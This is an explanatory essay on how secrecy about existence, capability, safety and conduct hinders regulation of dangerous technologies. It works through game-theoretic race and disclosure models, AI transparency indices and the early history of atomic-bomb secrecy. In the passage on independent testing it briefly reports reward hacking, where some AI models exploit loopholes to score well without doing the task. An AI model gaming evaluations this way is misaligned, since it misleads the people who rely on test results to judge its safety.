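# Why dangerous technologies are hard to regulate when their existence is secret

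## What outsiders must know before they can agree on limits

A dangerous technology is one whose accidents or misuse can harm many people who neither built nor bought it. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are the usual examples. Legislatures pass laws to limit such technologies, governments use treaties and inspections, and scientists or companies sometimes agree among themselves to hold back.

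All of these methods require people outside a project to know something about it. Nobody can negotiate over a laboratory they have never heard of, and a government willing to hold back if its rivals do the same needs a way to tell whether they do. Collective action therefore depends on public information about which projects are safe, as much as on legal authority or money. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something available to all, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Published safety information fits that definition, and like other public goods it tends to be in short supply, because the builder who produces it bears most of the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

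### Four things that builders can hide

A project is *secret* if the people who run it hide its existence, capability, safety or conduct from those it could harm. A project can therefore be secret even if the public knows it exists.

Outsiders must first know that a technology exists, because regulation starts when someone notices a problem. The legal scholar Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), calls a secret *deep* when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and *shallow* when the public understands that officials are withholding particular items. Real secrets lie along a continuum between the two. A legislator who knows that a weapons budget has a classified annex can demand a briefing, and can complain if she does not get one, but she cannot ask about a programme she has never heard of. Nobody invites the managers of an unknown project to negotiations,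 so any limits the known parties agree on will leave that project out.

Outsiders may know that a project exists without knowing what it can do. This makes it hard to define what a rule covers, because most rules need a threshold, such as an explosive yield, a degree of contagiousness, or a level of skill at some task. Drafters who have to guess the threshold will either restrict harmless work or miss dangerous work. Bargaining is also harder, because a government cannot judge a rival's offer to give something up without some idea of what the rival has.

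Outsiders need to know how safe a technology is as well as what it can do. Two laboratories can study the same virus and differ greatly in how likely it is to escape. Without evidence about safety, outsiders cannot assess the risk, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that regulators in this position may be too strict or too lenient. They add that AI companies may misjudge the safety of their own systems, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Disclosure can therefore also help outsiders find mistakes that insiders have missed.

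Conduct means what the managers do, especially after they have made a promise. Hidden conduct is hard to monitor or police, which also makes agreement harder to reach in the first place. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft book chapter from 2018, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that states must be able to tell which partners are cheating in order to punish them and deter others. If cheats can escape notice, they can exploit the states that comply, and that prospect may stop cooperation from starting. Askell and colleagues note that some parties to the debate on lethal autonomous weapons have cited the difficulty of monitoring them as a reason not to accept strict rules.

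### Why private knowledge is not enough

Suppose two rival governments have each stopped work on a weapon, and each learns from its spies that the other has stopped, but neither knows that its own halt has been discovered. Each must therefore consider that the other may still believe it is in a race and, if so, prudently assume that it will soon resume work. Both may then resume work, even though each had the information that should have reassured it.

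Outsiders lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that each person knows the fact. If every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, the lateness is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that she alone has heard. If one student then mentions it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

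An old puzzle in the same entry shows that the extra layers can change what people do. Two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one diner is messy. The cook announces this and says that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, concluded that she herself was the messy one, and wiped. The other did not wipe, so both faces must be messy, and both diners wipe their faces at the second ring. The announcement let each diner learn from the other's inaction, even though it told them only what both already knew.

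Public disclosure makes the existence of a dangerous technology common knowledge, because anyone can read the information and knows that others can too. Philosophers doubt that people ever attain common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires an endless chain of people knowing what others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaker versions that require only shared belief or an approximation. Restraint also requires only enough confidence, not certainty, and a simple game shows roughly how much is enough.

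### How much confidence restraint requires

An *assurance game* is a situation in which each party prefers restraint if, and only if, it is confident enough that the others will show restraint. Imagine several parties, each of which can develop a technology cautiously or race. The payoffs to any one of them, with numbers that are purely illustrative, are these:

| | All rivals are cautious | At least one rival races |
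|---|---|---|
| The party is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| The party races | 3 | 2 |

Every party does best when all are cautious. A party that races alone wins the race but faces a greater risk of disaster, so its payoff is 3 rather than 4. A cautious party with a racing rival loses the race and is also exposed to the rival's accidents.

Let P be the probability that all rivals are cautious. On average, caution is worth 4P and racing is worth 3P + 2(1 − P), or 2 + P. Caution is at least as good as racing only if 4P is at least 2 + P, which means P must be at least 2/3.

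P is the probability that all rivals are cautious, so the two-thirds threshold becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If each rival is cautious with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, three rivals give P = 0.9³ = 0.729, and the party holds back. If the party then learns of a fourth project, as reliable as the others, P falls to 0.656 and the party races.

The fourth project does not have to be real. The arithmetic is the same if a government trusts three known rivals to this degree and also thinks there is a one in ten chance that an undeclared laboratory is racing. Hidden existence does particular harm because the known rivals can raise confidence in themselves by admitting inspectors, but none of them can prove that no unknown project exists.

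Independence is a strong assumption. If all rivals respond to the same political climate, so that they tend to be cautious together or race together, P falls more slowly as their number grows. If they always make the same choice, P stays at 0.9 however many there are.

### When information alone fails

If the first to finish gained a lasting military or commercial lead, the payoff for racing alone might rise from 3 to 6. Racing would then be worth 6P + 2(1 − P), or 2 + 4P, against 4P for caution, a gap of 2 at every value of P. A party would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rivals would be cautious, so perfect public information about everyone's intentions would not change its best choice. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did.

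A penalty can make caution the better choice. Suppose there is a probability d that inspectors detect a party that races, and that they then impose a penalty F. The expected penalty for racing is dF, and caution is at least as good as racing when dF is at least 2. With F = 8, d must be at least 0.25. With F = 4, it must be at least 0.5, and if F is below 2, no detection rate is high enough. If the penalty applies to every racer and not only the first, caution is better than racing whenever dF exceeds 2, whatever rivals do, so the parties no longer need to trust one another.

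Secrecy lowers d, the chance that inspectors catch a violation. If a project is hidden well enough that they would catch one violation in fifty, the penalty F must be 100, and it is hard to think of a credible threat that large. Penalties also help in the milder game, where racing alone yields 3. There, an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers how confident a project must be that its rivals will be cautious, from 2/3 to 1/2, before caution is worthwhile. Caution then becomes worthwhile with four rivals who are each 90% likely to be cautious, which it was not without the penalty.

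### An early version of the argument for AI

Askell and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in 2019. They call development responsible when most people would tolerate its risks and the evidence for the risk estimates is also acceptable. A company cooperates if it keeps investing enough in responsible development and defects if it does not. They fear a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts safety spending to move faster and the others do the same to keep up. The companies would then end up in roughly the same competitive positions as they would have without the race, but with more dangerous products.

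For two companies they write the choice as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates, and let a, b, c and d stand for the payoffs from mutual cooperation, from cooperating alone, from defecting alone and from mutual defection (this d is a payoff, not the detection rate). Cooperation is rational if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 turn this into the two-thirds threshold. From the inequality come five factors that make cooperation more likely:

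- *High trust*: more confidence that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
- *Shared upside*: a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a higher a).
- *Low exposure*: a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher b).
- *Low advantage*: a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation (a lower c).
- *Shared downside*: a worse result when both defect (a lower d).

The factors can substitute for one another. For example, if an outside guarantee raised a stranded cautious party's payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2 even if no one disclosed anything.

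Transparency affects cooperation mostly through trust. When a company gives evidence of its intentions and actions, it raises the other company's estimate, p, of the chance that it will cooperate. The other company may then cooperate too, which gives the first more reason to trust it. A visible loss of trust has the reverse effect, making each side less trusting and less likely to cooperate. Askell and colleagues recommend opening more of AI development to oversight, preferably gradually and reciprocally, so that neither side ever has much to gain by backing out. They don't call for complete openness, which they think is not always necessary or sufficient for accountability.

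The analysis is theoretical and assumes that being first carries at least a moderate advantage, which the writers concede may not hold in AI. They also point out that repeated dealings make cooperation easier than a single round suggests. For the question of secrecy, their most awkward simplification is that both companies perfectly understand each other's actions and statements. They acknowledge that in reality it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. Agreements then have to rely on penalties, and the writers mention two suggestive cases. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects power plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions.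 This difference fits the detection condition, but two programmes in very different industries are too little evidence to settle the point.

### Telling everyone, or telling an inspector

*Confidential reporting* means giving information to a regulator, auditor or international body that does not publish it. It can help with assessing risk and monitoring. On its own, it does little to help outsiders notice the technology, since voters and rival governments learn nothing, and it creates no common knowledge among the parties.

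Carnegie and Carson explain why a state that catches another breaking the rules may keep quiet. Exposing the violation has benefits, but it can also reveal how the state found out, and the violator will adapt. In 1962 the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, to great diplomatic effect. In a memorandum of March 1963, the CIA complained that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." In 1978 American officials had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act against it.

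In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the same two scholars argue that an international organisation can ease this conflict if it can keep intelligence secret while analysing it and acting on it. Their draft chapter compares such an organisation to a bank vault, rather than the usual conveyor belt for information. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the states holding the intelligence still choose what to share and can do so in their own interest.

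A confidential body can also publish its verdict while keeping the evidence secret. Everyone then knows the verdict and knows that the others know it. This is enough for the assurance game if everyone also trusts the body, which is a lot to ask of a rival government.

### The case against disclosure

The main objection is that disclosure can spread the danger it is supposed to contain. The problem is plainest in *dual-use research*, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A paper that helps a vaccine designer may also help an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are an obvious case, but a bare idea can be enough, and showing that something is possible can encourage others to try to repeat it.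 Even a published fact becomes more dangerous when someone draws attention to it, because an adversary has many possible ways of doing harm to consider and the attention hints at which one to pursue.

The risk that disclosure will help imitators varies across the four kinds of secrecy. Announcing that a project exists, or what it can do, is the sort of demonstration that Bostrom worries about. An imitator usually learns much less from an accident record or a finding that a laboratory has kept its promises, although the access needed to prove compliance may also show an adversary what to exploit. Bostrom notes that concealment is also risky, because an adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

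Disclosure might also speed up a race, because the laggards would learn how far behind they are. The effect depends on the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

A less obvious difficulty is that news of cheating can lead to more cheating. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson accept that monitoring helps when states are too mistrustful to cooperate without it. But when states are already complying, they argue, publicity about a violation can drive others to violate too, either because they conclude that breaking the rule carries less stigma than they had thought or because the violator now threatens them directly. The assurance game shows a similar effect. Restraint is sustained when each of three rivals has a 0.9 chance of holding back, but once everyone learns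 that one of them is racing, P, the chance that all three hold back, falls to zero and restraint collapses.

Their formal model has three states. One may break a rule, a second wants to know whether it has, and a third, the enforcer, sees the violation and decides whether to reveal it. The enforcer tends to stay silent when it can do little to reverse the violation and fears that the news would lead others to break the rule too. The researchers find this pattern in declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation. Officials obscured programmes that they thought were irreversible and likely to be imitated, and otherwise shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise punishment.

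Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment of violations can undermine confidence in enforcement. This happens sooner when there are more parties. If an enforcer sees every violation but is known to publish only half of them, its silence about a rival raises the probability that the rival is cautious from 0.9 to about 0.95. With four such rivals, the chance that all are cautious is 0.81, comfortably above the two-thirds threshold. With ten, it is 0.58, which is below the threshold, so each party does better to race.

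## What models predict when buyers and rivals cannot see how safe a project is

Buyers, like regulators, may be able to see what a product does but not how safe it is. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how this can ruin a market. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but the buyer does not.

Suppose buyers value a safe product at 10 and an unsafe one at 4. A safe product costs 8 to make, an unsafe one costs 3, and half of the sellers are safe. If buyers could tell the products apart, both kinds would sell, with a gain of 2 from each safe product and 1 from each unsafe one. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer only the average value, which is 7. That does not cover the cost of a safe product, so the safe sellers leave, even though buyers value their products at more than they cost to make. Buyers realise that only unsafe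 products remain, and the price falls to 4.

If a share q of sellers is safe, buyers offer 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q. Safe sellers stay only if this price covers their cost of 8, which requires q to be at least 2/3. The assurance game has the same threshold only because of the numbers chosen. Even above the threshold, the market is fragile if sellers can choose how careful to be. When three-quarters of them are safe, the price is 8.5, so a safe seller earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns 5.5. Any safe seller can gain 5 by becoming unsafe, and each switch lowers the price for the other sellers.

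In Akerlof's model, buyers bear the consequences of what they buy, but many of the people a dangerous technology can harm did not buy it. If 3 of the 10 units of value in a safe product went to bystanders, a selfish buyer would pay only 7 for it. The safe sellers would then leave the market even if every product were labeled accurately.

### Why safe sellers should speak up

A seller that can prove its product is safe has an obvious reason to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, nearly every other seller must then reveal how safe its own product is. Suppose four sellers have already made their products, so production costs no longer affect their choices. Buyers would value the products at 10, 8, 6 and 4 if they knew how safe each one was.

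If nobody discloses anything, buyers pay the average value, 7, for each product. The makers of the two best products do better by publishing proof of what their products are worth. Buyers then know that any product without proof is worth 6 or 4, and they offer 5 for it, so the maker of the product worth 6 publishes too. Only the worst product is left, and buyers correctly take its maker's silence as a sign of low quality.

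If this always happened, governments would not need to force companies to publish what they know about safety. But the argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers are attentive, know that every seller has evidence, and can check it.

AI companies offer a test of these predictions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 builders of foundation models, the large AI models on which many products run, by checking which of 100 items of information each company published. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

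The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and set a higher bar for several of them. Also, only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change in method. The researchers had begun to ask companies for reports, and companies responded by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They had apparently been withholding many things they could easily have revealed, which would be surprising if buyers punished silence. Some companies have since disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, withheld them in 2025, and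 still finished in the top three.

### Why many sellers stay silent

Disclosure usually costs something. Suppose proof costs each of the four sellers 1.5. The maker of the product worth 8 still discloses, because it keeps 6.5 after paying for proof and would get 6 if it stayed silent along with the makers of the two worse products. The maker of the product worth 6 stays silent, because it gets 5 that way and would keep 4.5 by disclosing. Buyers therefore never learn which of the two worst products is better.

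For AI companies, the largest cost of disclosure may be legal. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about their training data, which is the subject of ongoing copyright litigation. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and a company that lists its sources may help other copyright holders sue it.

Proving a product's quality can also reveal a trade secret, and the seller of the best product may have the most to lose. Suppose that evidence for the product worth 10 would reveal a method worth 7 to its maker. Disclosure would leave the maker with 3, less than the 4 that even the worst product would fetch, so it stays silent. The maker of the product worth 8 discloses, and the other three products, worth 10, 6 and 4, sell for their average, about 6.7. The worst product now fetches 6.7 instead of 4, because buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller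 has a poor product. Computing power, the other input that companies are least willing to discuss, may be a secret of this kind, since the figures could help a rival work out what it would need to catch up.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when buyers are unsure whether a seller has any evidence. In the earlier example, half of the products are safe and worth 10, and half are unsafe and worth 4. If half of the makers in each group have tested their products, and those with good results publish them, the remaining products include two unsafe ones for every safe one, so buyers pay 6. A seller who knows that its product is unsafe gains 2 by staying silent, because buyers cannot distinguish it from a seller who never tested.

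Requiring sellers to publish any test results they have could make this worse. If buyers pay the average of 7 for an untested product, a seller who tests has an even chance of being paid 10 or 4. That also averages 7, minus the cost of the test, so no seller has a reason to test. The rule would need to require testing as well.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of a transparency index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. An outsider cannot tell whether the companies measured the risks and disliked the results or never measured them.

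A safety claim that nobody can check is weak evidence even when it is true, because the maker of an unsafe product can make the same claim. Most companies in the index publish evaluations of their models, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

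Independent testing can supply some of the missing information. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests from the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If buyers cannot see differences this large, a market for lemons can develop. But outsiders can test only the models they can access, so they cannot check a model that its developer keeps to itself.

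The reward for proving a product safe also depends on how many buyers check. If half of them ignore safety and pay 7 for any product, a proven safe product sells for 8.5 on average and an unproven one, which attentive buyers assume is unsafe, sells for 5.5. The reward for proof falls from 6 to 3. Business customers probably check more carefully than the public does, and the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon does too, but it scored far lower on transparency. The top three may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect than the companies with the most capable models.

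Five of those larger companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Under the Grossman-Milgrom argument, companies would not stay in the middle for long, because the better ones would gain by setting themselves apart from the worse.

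The index is an imperfect test because many of its indicators, such as water use, have little to do with safety, and because it records what companies publish rather than what buyers conclude. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades safety more directly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company earned more than a C+ in the institute's latest index. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. This is consistent with customers not paying for safety they cannot see, but competition between the companies could also have caused it.

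### A race in which rivals know each other's strength

Rivals want to know how far ahead or behind they are, and this knowledge can be dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of the danger. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as it should. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that harms every team.

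A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also the laggard's expected payoff. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It holds back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the laggard to overtake:

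leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and so an 80% risk of disaster. A gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk. Other values follow in the same way:

| Gap in capability | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The leader in a close race would prefer to be careful, but it knows the laggard can see a chance to overtake it and would take that chance.

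If each team knows only its own capability, a strong leader cannot see that a rival is close behind. With two teams, each team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87, so the risk of disaster is 13%. If someone publishes both capabilities, the teams learn that the gap is only 0.1, and the risk rises to 80%.

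Publication can also reduce the risk. If the capabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the leader at first knows only that it is weak, so it chooses a safety level of 0.33 and the risk is 67%. Once it learns that its rival is much weaker, it can slow down, and the risk falls to 20%.

Which effect is larger on average depends on enmity and on μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these average risks of disaster:

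| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 3, e = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities doubles the risk in the first row because close races are more common than weak winners. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close.

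In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they do not know even their own capability. This was plausible in 2013 because, as they point out, AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Today companies can follow their relative positions on public rankings. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one of them, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Frequent changes of leader suggest that the gap in capability is small, and the model predicts hardly any safety when it is.

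### When a small lead does not settle the race

That prediction is too bleak, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe in an online summary of their own work on technology races. Leading AI laboratories have regularly published results about their capabilities and have still invested significantly in safety. The three researchers blame the assumption that the best performer always wins, however small its lead. In the published version, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but add luck. Two states compete, and if their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

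exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners. Take two states that know they are equally capable. Without luck the gap is zero, so neither takes any precautions. With luck, suppose that both choose safety s and that one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It wins half of the time, so the change costs it ε/2 in extra disasters. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. The cost and the benefit balance when

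s = 2/(m × e), again with a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 0.5, both states take full precautions if m is at most 4. Safety falls to 0.5 at m = 8 and to 0.2 at m = 20. Two rivals can therefore know that they are level without endangering anyone, if m is low enough, meaning that the outcome of the race is uncertain enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all possible capabilities. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. Below that point, the main danger comes from weak states that gamble because they do not know how they compare with their rival. With public information, some of these states learn that they are too far behind for the gamble to be worthwhile. Others learn that they are close, but this tempts them less when a small lead brings little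 advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities helps most in the early stages of research or in new fields, where progress is uncertain. They think private knowledge is safer near the end of a race, when everybody knows what remains to be done. This advice is hard to follow because m is, as they concede, difficult to measure, and their model assumes that both states know it. They suggest that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress may add to the risk, presumably because states then act as if the race were more decisive than it is.

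A wide gap may not make a hostile laggard more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks, finds that a moderately adversarial laggard waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite other work in which a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high. They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, for example when both sides run laboratories that might leak. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer, so the risk rises whatever the rivals know about each other.

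### Four races from the Cold War and after

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with historical cases. They treat the first satellite launches as a close race that public information made more intense. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying to launch its own satellite, did so four months later. The paper's example of a wide and public gap is the one between states with and without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states without the weapons have not tried to close it.

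In the race for long-range missiles, the Soviet Union's supposed lead did not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Of the four cases, this one best supports disclosure, but only disclosure that others can check, because Khrushchev's public claims were false.

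South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. No rival raced to match the programme, probably because its progress was secret. Secrecy also protected the programme, because foreign governments that did not realise how advanced it was responded only moderately.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot also test it. The Sputnik case shows more clearly that a government hurried than that it accepted a greater risk of disaster. In their online summary, the researchers caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

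### Knowing how safe a rival is

Both models vary what rivals know about each other's capability, but not what they know about each other's safety. In the models, a team that knows its rival's capability can calculate how careful the rival will be, so the rival has nothing more to disclose. Real governments and companies cannot make this calculation. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels only as a possible refinement.

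Rivals would also need evidence about safety to reach an agreement, which neither model allows. In the race with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety without an agreement is 0.2, so the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. If both agreed to take full precautions and did so, the leader would win without a disaster, and they would receive 1 and 0.5, five times as much each.

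But the laggard would be tempted to cheat. By lowering its safety to just below 0.9, it could win the race and expect almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. Inspectors would have to see its precautions to notice, because its capability would not have changed. An expected penalty of 0.4 would remove the temptation, so if the inspectors had an even chance of catching the laggard, the penalty would have to be 0.8.

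The models therefore give no general reason to hide evidence about safety, even where they give a reason to hide capability. In practice, it is hard to reveal one without revealing the other. A developer that shows why its system is safe may have to explain which dangerous tasks the system can perform, and inspectors who check a weapons laboratory's precautions will learn something about its weapons. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman have modelled this conflict for arms control. In a close and decisive race, an inspection that reassured rivals about each other's precautions could also show them how close they are, which would give the one behind a stronger reason to cheat.

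## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Physicists tried to keep the atomic bomb secret before any government did. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently escaped from the Nazis to England, thought of a chain reaction in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and frees two more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

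In January 1939, Szilard heard in New York that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

By mid-March both Fermi and Szilard had found that fission releases neutrons, so a chain reaction was at least conceivable. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues, and *Physical Review* held back the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then tried to recruit other physicists to a wider plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals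 would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington agreed to it, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April 1939 they published an estimate of three or four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Weart credits this paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments, and in Germany three physicists wrote to government ministries. Official research began in both countries.

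The French group decided to publish partly because they doubted that other physicists would withhold their results. They had heard of the secrecy pact only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community, and Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. They also thought it was pointless to hold back because they believed physicists everywhere were working on the question, although only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. An inaccurate American press release then led them to think that somebody had already announced their result.

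Better information might not have been enough, though. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the group wanted to publish first to help raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany.

### The censorship of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, but those in neutral America kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to impose secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

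Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold another, which predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection to fission.

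Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Weart writes that within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was complete, without any help from the government.

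Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed only American editors to cooperate, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few journals. He also promised authors that he would eventually publish their work with its original date. The war probably mattered most, because France was falling as he wrote his letters.

### Did secrecy keep graphite from Germany?

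The best evidence that this censorship reduced danger concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

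In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure for graphite's neutron absorption than the Americans had, and concluded that graphite would not work. The German programme concentrated on heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart, writing in 1976, thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

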